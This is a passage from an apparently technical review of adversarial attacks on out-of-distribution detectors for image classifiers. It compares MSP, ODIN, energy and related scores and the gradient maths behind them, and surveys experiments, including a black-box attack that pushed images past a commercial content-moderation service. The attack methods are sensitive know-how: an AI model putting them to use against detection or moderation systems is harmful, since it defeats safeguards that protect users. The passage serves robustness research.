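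For MSP on CIFAR-10, perturbing both familiar images and outliers lowered the AUROC much more than doubling the pixel budget did. With only the familiar images perturbed, raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered the AUROC from 0.578 to 0.448. Keeping the budget at 4/255 and perturbing the outliers as well lowered it to 0.013. Each extra brightness level adds less than the one before, while perturbing the outliers lets the attacker move their scores too.

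Defended detectors show the same ordering. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a lower AUROC when the attack perturbs both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs than when it perturbs only one of the two.

### What a one-sided 0.5 means in use

A one-sided AUROC of 0.5 can describe two quite different failures, because an engineer normally sets the threshold in advance, on untouched familiar images.

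If an attacker's perturbations to the outliers lower the AUROC to 0.5, the detector has practically stopped working. The outliers score much like familiar images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts about 95% of the outliers.

If the attacker perturbs the familiar images instead, they score much like ordinary outliers, so the detector rejects them about as often. Chen and colleagues' MSP detector rejected about 48% of untouched outliers on CIFAR-10, so it would reject nearly half of the perturbed familiar images. A detector that rejects more outliers would also reject more of these images.

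Which test is more realistic depends on what the attacker can change. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider the one-sided AUROC more reasonable in practice and say they included the two-sided one to show how the scores move. The one-sided test fits an attacker who puts a sticker on a mailbox, because the real stop signs stay unchanged. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) describes an attacker who tampers with a self-driving car's input feed so that fog over the road looks familiar. An attacker with that much access could alter every frame, whether it shows a stop sign or a mailbox, and the two-sided figure would then be the relevant one.

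### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

Lyons Keenan and colleagues repeated the outlier-exposure test with a different network, ResNet-18. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with a set of sample outliers, scored images with GEN, which uses a generalised form of entropy, and attacked for 40 steps at 8/255. Across six outlier sets, AUROC averaged 0.966 without an attack, 0.030 with perturbed familiar images and 0.010 with perturbed outliers. With both groups perturbed, it did not exceed 0.001 on any outlier set. Training on clean outliers gave no useful protection here either, although the method was one of the two best in their comparison without an attack.

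Their check on the number of steps used only their own detector, which is trained on perturbed images. Its two-sided AUROC was 0.622 after 10 steps, 0.618 after 40 and 0.618 after 120. Using more than 10 steps may therefore add little on some networks, although the OpenMax result is a reason not to rely on this. *RODEO* reports that attacks of 1,000 steps lowered the mean AUROC of two novelty detectors to about 0.01, from 0.842 for CSI and 0.886 for MSAD. Neither detector is built on an ordinary classifier, so the comparison with post-hoc detectors is only indirect.

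Stoica and colleagues repeated the test most recently, in May 2026. They attacked five post-hoc scores on ResNet-18 networks for 40 steps, perturbing either the familiar images or the outliers, and averaged the results over three training runs. One score, fDBD, estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, with perturbed familiar images first and perturbed outliers second.

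| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.684 / 0.578 | 0.487 / 0.251 | 0.279 / 0.038 |
| Energy | 0.723 / 0.552 | 0.512 / 0.229 | 0.208 / 0.032 |
| GEN | 0.720 / 0.569 | 0.524 / 0.241 | 0.260 / 0.035 |
| ODIN | 0.691 / 0.526 | 0.504 / 0.259 | 0.248 / 0.056 |
| fDBD | 0.762 / 0.695 | 0.589 / 0.435 | 0.355 / 0.179 |

Perturbed outliers did more damage than perturbed familiar images for every score and budget. The scores were weaker still on CIFAR-100. When only one of the two groups was perturbed, all ten figures were between 0.43 and 0.55 at 2/255, and none was above 0.19 at 8/255. The energy score fell to 0.021 with perturbed familiar images and 0.052 with perturbed outliers.

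In Chen and colleagues' test at 1/255, ODIN kept almost three times the AUROC of MSP, but much of that lead probably came from an attack that did not match ODIN's score. When Stoica and colleagues computed the gradient of whichever score they were testing, ODIN did about as well as MSP on CIFAR-10.

At small budgets, Stoica and colleagues' figures are much milder than the earlier ones, even after allowing for the one-sided attack. They do not list the AUROC of MSP without an attack, but it averages about 0.90 on the same six outlier sets in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Starting from that value, the bell-curve formula converts the one-sided figures at 2/255 to a two-sided AUROC of roughly 0.28, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 0.012 at the same budget. The two studies used different networks, attack objectives and, in part, outliers, and neither tested which of these differences matters.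 The damage from a change of one or two brightness levels therefore seems to vary a good deal between classifiers. At 8/255, the same calculation gives less than 0.001 for MSP on Stoica and colleagues' networks, in line with the 0.002 that Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured on a transformer.

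## Can noise and generated images be made to look familiar?

The outliers in the tests so far were mostly photographs, which can share content with a training class, as the bird pictures did with CIFAR-10. Random noise shares no content with any class, so if an attacker can still make a classifier confident about it, the confidence must come from the network and the optimization, not from any likeness to the training images.

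### Far from the data, a ReLU network becomes certain

Some noise can be made to look familiar without careful optimization. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks assigns a confidence near 1 to almost any input that is scaled up far enough. The family includes networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

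1. Each ReLU unit is either on (it passes its input) or off (it outputs zero). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to weighted sums, so every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many patterns, and these divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides.
2. Take an image x and multiply all its values by a growing factor α. The points αx form a ray that starts at the all-black image and passes through x. Each region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that has left a region can't re-enter it. The ray must therefore reach a last region and stay there.
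3. In that last region the logit of class k is α·sₖ + aₖ, where the slope sₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change.
4. The class with the largest slope, k*, pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α. Its softmax probability is

p = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(sₖ − sₖ*) + aₖ − aₖ*)), summed over the other classes

Every difference sₖ − sₖ* is negative, so the sum shrinks to zero and p approaches 1.

With three classes, slopes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and constants of zero, the top probability is 0.67 at α = 10 and 0.993 at α = 50. The proof fails only if two classes share the largest slope. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in any region, so ties occur only in a negligible set of directions. They consider a violation of this assumption hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

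ODIN's rescaling does not help, because dividing all the logits by a constant T only increases the α needed to approach the same limit. With T = 1000, the made-up network's softmax score reaches 0.993 at α = 50,000 instead of α = 50. In the limit, the energy score rates an input as very familiar if the largest slope is positive, but as very unfamiliar if all the slopes are negative.

Not all classifiers have this fault. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network gives every class nearly the same probability far from all the training images. Its logits are sums of functions that each peak at a training image and decay to zero with distance, so all the logits approach zero.

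The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 and so cannot be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied uniform random noise by a factor α and looked for the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers (SVHN).

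They then clipped the scaled images to the valid range. On all four networks, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95%. These images are valid, but they are very different from the original noise. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the colour values end up at the maximum, so the picture is mostly white.

### Noise optimized within a budget

The theorem concerns inputs far from the training data, not perturbations of limited size. Hein and colleagues tested such perturbations in a separate experiment on the same networks, using projected gradient descent with a fixed budget.

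Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half were uniform random values. Each image was then blurred and its contrast stretched to the full range. The attack ran for 200 steps to raise the largest class probability. The table gives the results for ordinarily trained networks, with MSP as the detector's score.

| Training set | Confidence on own test images | Confidence on noise, before → after | AUROC against noise, before → after |
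|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 → 1.000 | 0.998 → 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 → 1.000 | 0.943 → 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 → 1.000 | 0.827 → 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 → 1.000 | 0.672 → 0.000 |

After the attack, FPR95 was 100% on all four networks. The optimized images still looked like noise and did not visibly resemble the training images.

But the budget was 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels. That is nearly ten times the 8/255 that researchers usually treat as the upper limit for a small change, and anyone could see the difference. The experiment shows that any noise image can easily be changed into one that gets a confident prediction, but not that a change of one or two brightness levels would be enough.

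Noise was also not always easy to detect before it was perturbed. On the MNIST network it was the easiest of the four outlier sets to detect, but on both CIFAR networks it was the hardest of five, which included house numbers and photographs. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, MSP also accepted 82% of the noise. Blurring may be part of the reason, since it gives the noise smooth patches like those in photographs. The 46% confidence on the MNIST network is much lower than the 91% that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured on noise with a digit classifier. Hein and colleagues trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights known to reduce overconfidence, and used different noise.

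### Noise and photographs at 8 and 16 brightness levels

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, in *Better the Devil you Know*, used budgets closer to those of later studies and compared noise directly with other starting images. The group published the work in November 2019 as *Analyzing the robustness of open-world machine learning*. They attacked two detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN on a DenseNet and a confidence-calibrated classifier. The second is trained to give flat outputs on synthetic outliers, so it is not a post-hoc detector.

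The starting images came from ImageNet, VOC12 (another photograph collection), 10,000 photographs gathered online, MNIST, and 10,000 images of Gaussian noise. For each image, the attack randomly picked a CIFAR-10 class other than the one the network predicted and took 100 steps to raise that class's probability. Both detectors used thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the share of attacked outliers that each detector accepted.

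| Starting images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |
| MNIST | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Online photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |

Without an attack, ODIN accepted less than 22% of each outlier set. With perturbations of size 16/255, it accepted nearly everything except the noise. But when Sehwag and colleagues repeated the noise attack on a wide residual network (WRN-28-10), nearly 100% of the noise images passed ODIN. The earlier failure was therefore due to the DenseNet, or to the way the attack worked on it, rather than to noise being too far from any class for a modest change to disguise it.

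One cause may be that the attack optimized the probability of the chosen class rather than ODIN's score. With T = 1000, that score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average logit. An image can have a softmax probability close to 1 even when this gap is modest, so the attack may have made the classifier confident about the noise without giving the noise a high ODIN score. Sehwag and colleagues did not test this explanation.

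The calibrated classifier accepted fewer than half of the attacked images from each set, and doubling the perturbation budget changed little. Even an attack with no limit on the perturbation did not get close to 100% acceptance. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the network's gradients gave the attack no useful direction. If so, the low acceptance rates are due more to a weak attack than to a robust detector.

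### Searching an image generator

An attacker can also search the images a generator can produce for a suitable outlier, instead of changing pixels directly. Hu and Pang (2025) did this in *Fooling machine learning models* with StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network whose generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). They trained one generator on photographs of human faces and another on cartoon faces, so every image they generated was an outlier for a classifier of CIFAR-10 objects or road signs.

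Their attack adjusts z and leaves both networks fixed. It starts from a random code and compares the classifier's output on G(z) with its output on a real image of the class the attacker wants. Against ODIN, it usually measured the difference as the squared distance between the two outputs. The attack backpropagates the gradient of that distance through the classifier and then the generator to z, and updates z to reduce the distance for up to 5,000 steps.

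This perturbation is not small, because there is no limit on how much a pixel may change and a new latent code changes the whole image. The only restriction is that the generator must be able to produce the result.

Hu and Pang counted an attack as successful only if the image passed ODIN and the classifier assigned it the chosen class. They made ten attempts per class, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 430 for the road signs. In the table, "full access" means that the attacker could compute gradients.

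| Classifier | Unattacked outliers that ODIN accepted | Full access, faces / cartoons | Queries only, faces / cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 55% | 96% / 87% | 45% / 59% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 46% | 93% / 86% | 40% / 50% |
| Road signs, WideResNet | 9% | 94% / 75% | 37% / 31% |
| Road signs, DenseNet | 11% | 88% / 69% | 14% / 10% |

ODIN was already a poor detector on CIFAR-10, where it accepted about half of the outliers without any attack. Getting past it there is not difficult, although an unattacked outlier would both pass and be assigned to a given class only about 5% of the time. The road signs are a better test because ODIN rejected about nine in ten ordinary outliers, and with 43 classes an unattacked one would meet both conditions less than 0.3% of the time. Attacks with full access raised this rate to between 69% and 94%.

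The objective mattered here too. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet with human faces, replacing the squared distance with cross-entropy cut the success rate against ODIN from 96% to 75%. Switching the optimizer to Adam raised it to 99%.

### When the attacker can only send queries

The last column of the table comes from a black-box version of the attack. Hu and Pang used Powell's method, which changes z along one direction at a time, keeps the best point it finds on each line, and uses only the value of the objective. They allowed up to 25,000 queries per image. For several networks, the attack never reached one or more of the classes.

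They also compared their search with black-box attacks on pixels, using a road-sign classifier that had no detector. The generator search reached the chosen class for 89% to 92% of images, compared with about 27% for the best pixel attack. But the pixel attacks had to stay within 8/255 and the generator search had no such limit, so the gap is due as much to this extra freedom as to a better method.

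Sehwag and colleagues ran a black-box attack on Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, which returns scores for five labels: safe, suggestive, explicit, gore and drugs. The attack estimates the slope of a score by slightly altering some pixels and observing how the score changes. Altering every value separately would take more than 3,000 queries per step even for an image as small as CIFAR's, so the attack alters random groups of pixels together.

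The attack started from 30 images that the service rated safe: ten handwritten digits, ten small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and ten images of noise. Without access to the service's weights, it pushed all 30 into each of the other four labels, with about 3,000 queries on average and a mean confidence of 0.7. The target was a classifier, not an OOD detector, and a strict threshold might have rejected images at 0.7.

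### What the choice of starting image decides

Sehwag and colleagues point out that a pixel budget on a meaningful image preserves content that the attacker needs to keep. For example, someone who wants to flood Clarifai's human moderators with false alarms needs pictures that stay harmless while the service classifies them as explicit. Noise has no such content, so the budget measures only how close an accepted image is to an arbitrary starting point. An attacker who is free to submit any image can ignore the budget, as Hu and Pang did.

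The starting image also affects how hard the attack is, but the effect differs between detectors. Digits were the easiest images to get past ODIN at 16/255 and the hardest to get past the calibrated classifier. A detector that withstands one set of attacked outliers may therefore fail on another. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), a follow-up to Sehwag and colleagues' work, tested six detectors and found that 22 kinds of ordinary image corruption could either help or hurt detection significantly. An attack optimized against the detector and the classifier together succeeded close to 100% of the time.

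None of these studies tested a detector on noise perturbed by only one brightness level, which was enough to make Chen and colleagues' natural outliers look familiar. It is still unknown whether noise needs a larger perturbation than a photograph on the same network.

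## Why do softmax and energy scores inherit the classifier's brittleness?

MSP, the maximum logit, ODIN and the energy score are all computed from the classifier's logits. Attacks on the predicted class work by changing those logits, so attacks on these scores exploit the same sensitivity to small pixel changes. But the scores combine the logits differently, and some can change even when every class probability stays the same.

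### Four scores from the same logits

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an image with logits z₁ to z_K as

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of softmax. One large logit is enough to make this sum large, so familiar images tend to have very negative energies. The maximum logit score is the largest of the zᵢ, and the negative energy is between 0 and log K above it.

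ODIN divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax. At T = 1000, its score depends mainly on the average gap between the top logit and the others, a result that *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* derives from a series expansion.

A three-class example shows the differences. In the second row, the top logit has increased by 3, and in the third row, all three logits have increased by 3.

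| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Average gap (ODIN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.629 | 2 | −2.46 | 1.25 |
| 5, 1, 0.5 | 0.971 | 5 | −5.03 | 4.25 |
| 5, 4, 3.5 | 0.629 | 5 | −5.46 | 1.25 |

Adding the same number to all the logits multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so MSP stays the same while the energy falls by exactly 3. Liu and colleagues express the relation between the two scores as

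log MSP = E + maximum logit

For the first row this gives −2.46 + 2 = −0.46, which is log 0.629.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" presents the energy score's response to shifts shared by all logits as its main advantage. On a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN had maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Averaged over six outlier sets, the energy score cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% relative to MSP. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets, Textures and SVHN.

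Liu and colleagues also argue, partly correctly, that energy follows the probability density of the images because training pushes it down on the training data. With logits of 2, 1 and 0.5 and class 1 correct, the training loss pushes the top logit up with a strength of 0.371 and the other two down with strengths of 0.231 and 0.140, which slightly lowers the energy. But these pushes sum to zero, and adding the same constant to every logit for an image leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels never determine how low the image's energy should be. An attacker can lower an outlier's energy without making any class more probable.

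### The same gradients in different proportions

If a score s depends on the image only through the logits, the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the pixels as

∇s = Σᵢ (∂s/∂zᵢ) ∇zᵢ

Here ∇zᵢ lists how logit i responds to each pixel value. The derivative of log Σ exp(zᵢ) with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the whole sum, which is the softmax probability pᵢ. So

∇(−E) = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

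∇ log MSP = ∇z_top − Σᵢ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

The second line follows from the relation between log MSP and energy. A classifier attack raises the loss −log p_y for the correct class y, and its gradient is

∇(−log p_y) = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇zᵢ − ∇z_y

All three are weighted sums of the same K logit gradients. For logits of 2, 1 and 0.5, the weights are:

| What the attacker raises | Weight on ∇z₁ | Weight on ∇z₂ | Weight on ∇z₃ | Sum |
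|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative energy | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 1 |
| log MSP | 0.371 | −0.231 | −0.140 | 0 |
| Log of ODIN's score, times T (T = 1000, no preprocessing) | 0.666 | −0.333 | −0.333 | 0 |
| Classifier loss, class 1 correct | −0.371 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0 |

The last row is the MSP row with the signs reversed. When the network classifies a familiar image correctly, an inlier attack on MSP and a classifier attack therefore take the same first step. They diverge once another class overtakes the correct one. The classifier attack keeps raising the new top class's probability, which makes the network confident again in a wrong answer, while the inlier attack starts lowering that probability.

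Chen and colleagues' attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier left it with little accuracy. A maximum softmax probability (MSP) threshold that rejects 5% of untouched images rejected only 0.06% of the attacked ones, so the attacked images generally scored as more in-distribution than ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs.

Raising an outlier's log maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the same as a targeted attack on the classifier toward the class it already predicts. Attacks on energy and the maximum logit also exploit shifts common to all logits, because their weights on the logit gradients sum to 1. Attacks on the classifier or on MSP don't use these shifts, which leave the softmax probabilities unchanged.

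### How far one step moves a score

The earlier example of a sign step, in which every slope was 0.1 or −0.1, is a special case of a first-order estimate for a step of size ε:

change in score ≈ ε · Σⱼ |∂s/∂xⱼ|

For a CIFAR image and ε = 1/255, the change is about 12 times the average absolute slope.

In the three-class example, the top logit has to rise by 3 to lift MSP from 0.629 to 0.971. If the other logits don't move, an average slope of 0.25 is enough at 1/255, and 0.03 at 8/255. With a slope of 0.25, changing one colour value from black to full brightness moves the logit by 0.25, so the network need not depend much on any single pixel. Lowering the house number's energy from −7.11 to the CIFAR-10 image's −11.19 would take an average slope of about 0.34 at 1/255. These estimates assume that the slopes don't change as the perturbation grows.

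An ImageNet-style image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image, but the average slope is usually smaller. If it were the same, changing every value by one brightness level would move the score by about 590 times that slope instead of 12. To see how the slopes can shrink, suppose each CIFAR pixel becomes a block of 7 × 7 identical pixels, and the network begins by averaging every block. Each value then has 1/49 of its former slope, so the sum of the slopes is unchanged and a change of one level moves the score as much as before.

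*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that linear classifiers that told handwritten 3s from 7s behaved almost identically at 28 × 28 and 200 × 200 pixels, although the larger images have 51 times as many values. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves more generally that digits enlarged b times along each side are exactly as hard to fool as the originals if the attacker's budget also grows by a factor of b. That factor applies to a budget measured as Euclidean distance, because copying each pixel b² times multiplies the distance by b and leaves the change per pixel the same.

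This proof concerns what the best possible classifier could achieve, and ordinary training may do worse. In the same work, a normally trained network was far easier to fool on enlarged digits than on the originals. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures, the sum of absolute slopes before training grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so 49 times as many inputs would give 7 times the change.

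Recent measurements also show vulnerability growing less than proportionally with image size. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares the same kinds of image at sizes from 64 to 400, using an attack that could aim for any wrong class. The mean squared change needed fell from 0.000667 to 0.000043 on one dataset and from 0.000315 to 0.000057 on another, so the root-mean-square change per pixel fell by factors of 3.9 and 2.4. If the sizes are side lengths, the largest images had 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, and the square-root rule would give a factor of about 6. All four works studied classifiers, so their relevance to detection scores depends on the shared logit gradients.

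### When the softmax gradient fades

The gradient of log MSP can also be written as

∇ log MSP = Σ pᵢ (∇z_top − ∇zᵢ), summed over the classes other than the top one

The weights in this sum add up to 1 − MSP. They total 0.371 at an MSP of 0.629 but only 0.029 at an MSP of 0.971, so the gradient becomes about 13 times smaller if the logit gradients stay the same. The maximum logit and the energy do not saturate this way, because the weights in their gradients always add up to 1.

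Saturation makes softmax scores look more robust than they are. Suppose a familiar image has only two serious candidate classes and the top logit leads by 6, which gives an MSP of 0.9975. A perturbation that removes the whole lead lowers MSP to 0.5, but the first-order estimate predicts a fall only to 0.983 because it uses the tiny slope at the starting point. The slope grows as the lead shrinks, and a sign step moves every pixel by the full amount however small the gradient is.

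The attack can fail if rounding removes part of the gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1. This happens when the top logit leads the others by about 17, and that logit then drops out of the computed gradient. An attacker can avoid this by attacking the gap between the logits directly, or by dividing the logits by a temperature as ODIN does.

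Outliers pose less difficulty. An attack that raises an outlier's MSP meets the faded gradient only when the score is already close to 1.

### ODIN already contains a sign step

ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and slightly perturbs the image. The temperature undoes most of the squashing in softmax. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes this as moving the softmax score back to logit space and notes that it usually helps more than perturbing the image. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), this insight led researchers to use the maximum logit directly. ODIN's score still differs from the maximum logit because it depends on how far the top logit is above the others, and doesn't change when every logit shifts by the same amount.

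The expansion behind ODIN also has a smaller term, the average squared gap divided by 2T, which lowers the score. In-distribution images tend to have larger squared gaps than outliers with the same average gap, because their gaps vary more. A photograph of a dog gets high logits for both "dog" and "cat" and much lower ones for "car" and "truck". A large T makes this penalty negligible, and raising T beyond about 100 has little further effect.

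Energy scores respond to temperature in the opposite way from softmax scores. When Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 towards 1000, the energy scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs became harder to tell apart. At a high temperature, the energy depends almost entirely on the average of all the logits, so the top logit counts no more than the others.

ODIN's change to the image is a small sign-gradient step:

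x̃ = x + η · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

where S is the largest probability at temperature T. This is an outlier attack with one step and a small budget, and ODIN applies it to every image. Chen and colleagues used η = 0.0004 for road signs, 0.0014 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0028 for CIFAR-100. Their attacker's budget was 0.0039, or one brightness level.

The step improves detection because it raises the scores of familiar images more than those of outliers. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, CIFAR-10 images tended to have a larger sum of absolute slopes than most outliers, even those with the same softmax score, so the same step raises their scores further. This advantage disappears with a larger η, probably because the linear estimate stops being accurate.

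ODIN's step partly undoes an attack on an inlier but adds to an attack on an outlier, assuming the slopes stay the same throughout. An inlier attack on CIFAR-10 lowers the log score by 0.0039 times the sum of absolute slopes, and ODIN's step restores 0.0014 times that sum, a little over a third of the loss. For an outlier, the step and the attack move the image in the same direction, by a total of 0.0053 per value.

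Larger slopes should also make it easier to lower the scores of familiar images. Yet in Stoica and colleagues' test, perturbed outliers degraded ODIN more than perturbed familiar images did. That test used a different network, and the slopes at the starting point may be poor predictors of how far the score can move over 40 steps.

### Clipping, pruning and rescaling

Several later methods change the features before computing a score. Gursoy and Mansard list three in their review of post-hoc methods. ReAct clips large activations in the last layers, ASH removes some activations, and SCALE multiplies activations by a factor.

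Shaping the features changes how much each one contributes to the logits. Suppose an outlier has three features of 0.5, 1 and 4, and a class logit is their plain sum, 5.5. A ceiling of 2 cuts the third feature and lowers the logit to 3.5. Raising the third feature further no longer changes the logit, so its gradient is zero. But an attacker can still raise the other two features to 2, which gives a logit of 6, higher than the 5 of a familiar image with features of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.

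Pruning sets some gradients to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A scaling factor that depends on the activations adds a gradient term that comes from the same features. Gursoy and Mansard subtract each class's average logit before computing energy, which changes the weights pᵢ but not the logit gradients ∇zᵢ. GEN, the generalised entropy score, uses only the softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it, and its weights sum to zero, as MSP's do.

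None of these changes makes the network's features less sensitive to the pixels. They may still change how large a perturbation the attacker needs, but the chain rule alone doesn't determine whether they do. In Stoica and colleagues' test, GEN did about as badly as MSP and energy at 8/255.

### What energy cannot see

Small pixel changes can shift the energy a lot, but some large changes in the features don't affect it. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) analyses the feature directions in which the energy stays constant.

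Let h be the feature vector and W the weight matrix of the last layer, so that the logits are Wᵀh (plus constants). If a vector v is in the null space of Wᵀ, meaning Wᵀv = 0, then h and h + v have the same logits, and therefore the same energy, MSP and maximum logit. For example, suppose a network has three features and two classes, and its logits are the first two features. Images with features (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 50) then get identical scores.

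The null space has at least as many dimensions as the number of features minus the number of classes. In one of the networks that Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested, with 128 features and ten CIFAR-10 classes, it has at least 118 dimensions. Outside the null space, the energy may still change very little along the direction of W's smallest singular value, where the layer stretches a vector least.

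Their remedy changes training, so it is not post-hoc. They add a linear layer that reduces the number of features and a penalty that pushes up the smallest singular value. With VOS, which trains on synthetic outliers, reducing the features to 96 and adding the penalty lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 33.7% to 28.2% and raised AUROC from 0.922 to 0.948, averaged over five runs. Reducing the features to ten, which should remove the new last layer's null space, raised FPR95 to 37.6%, worse than with no change.

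The explanation for the gain is not entirely convincing. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the combined map from the original 128 features to ten logits still discards at least 118 dimensions. The improvement presumably comes from how the retrained network arranges its features.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that the blind directions could be used in attacks, but their main experiments use only unperturbed outliers. These directions help an attacker because an outlier has to match only the logits of familiar images, which are ten numbers for CIFAR-10, and its features can otherwise stay unusual. Scores that measure distance in feature space are sensitive to these unusual features, although an attacker can target the features too.

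### Are the fragile patterns real evidence?

The gradients show how the logits respond to faint patterns, but not why training produces that response. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of these patterns are real evidence about the class. In their account, photographs of a class share patterns that predict the label on new photographs too, but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features. A network trained only for accuracy learns any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

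The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a network on images with wrong labels. Ilyas et al. slightly perturbed each image in a training set until an ordinary network misclassified it, for example a dog as a cat, and then stored it with the wrong label. They trained a new network on these images. Almost every label looks wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images far better than chance. The perturbations that turned dogs into "cats" must therefore have carried something that really goes with cats.

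Critics accepted the experiment but disputed how much it explains. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed perturbations that exploited quirks of a single network and did not transfer to others. Networks trained on images perturbed and relabelled in this way did not learn to classify ordinary images. Goh (2019) noted that, when the wrong labels are random, the perturbed images may also contain weak traces of features that people can see, which could account for part of the trained network's accuracy.

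An outlier attack has the same immediate effect on a detector whether the patterns it exploits are real features or quirks. If they are real features, the attack adds faint regularities associated with trucks to an image of a house number, and the truck logit rises because the network detects patterns it learned in training. If they are quirks, the logit still rises, but for no good reason. A score computed only from the logits can't distinguish the two cases. The two views do make different predictions about other networks, since a perturbation made of real features should also work on a different classifier trained on the same data. These experiments tested only classifiers, so applying their findings to detectors is an inference.

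### How much does the detector really inherit?

The claim that these scores inherit the classifier's brittleness can be partly proved. If no allowed perturbation moves any logit by more than m, then the maximum logit and the energy also move by at most m, and the log of the maximum softmax probability moves by at most 2m. These scores can therefore be brittle only if the logits are.

A classifier can be brittle without its detector being brittle. Suppose an image has logits of 5, 4.9 and 0, and a tiny perturbation changes them to 4.9, 5 and 0. The predicted class flips, but the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and the energy stay the same. Conversely, a perturbation that raises every logit by 3 changes the energy by 3 but leaves every class probability the same. The perturbations that work best against the class also tend to point in different directions from those that work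 best against the score.

Chen and colleagues' road-sign network had a fairly robust classifier but a weak detector. It classified most images correctly under an attack of 1/255 on the classifier, but an attack of the same size on the detector raised MSP's FPR95 from 1.1% to 97.6%. The two tests are not quite equivalent, because the detector attack perturbed the outliers as well as the road signs.

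Across the three ordinary networks that Chen and colleagues trained, MSP's robustness matched the classifier's, as expected if MSP inherits the classifier's brittleness. Outlier exposure on the road signs broke this pattern, raising MSP's AUROC under attack but lowering the classifier's accuracy under attack from 88.5% to 84.0%. One likely reason is that this training separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs more widely, since FPR95 without an attack fell from 1.13% to 0.02%. A perturbation then has to move the logits further before the scores overlap.

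## Do detectors that measure distance in feature space escape?

Distance-based detectors compare hundreds or thousands of an image's features with those of the training images, so they can reject an outlier that has ordinary logits but unusual features. This helps on unmodified images but much less under attack, because an attacker can optimize the features as well.

### What each score compares

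In the formulas below, z is the feature vector of the image under test.

The Mahalanobis score describes each class k by its average feature vector μₖ. A single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, records how widely the training features spread around their class averages in each direction. The distance to class k is

MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

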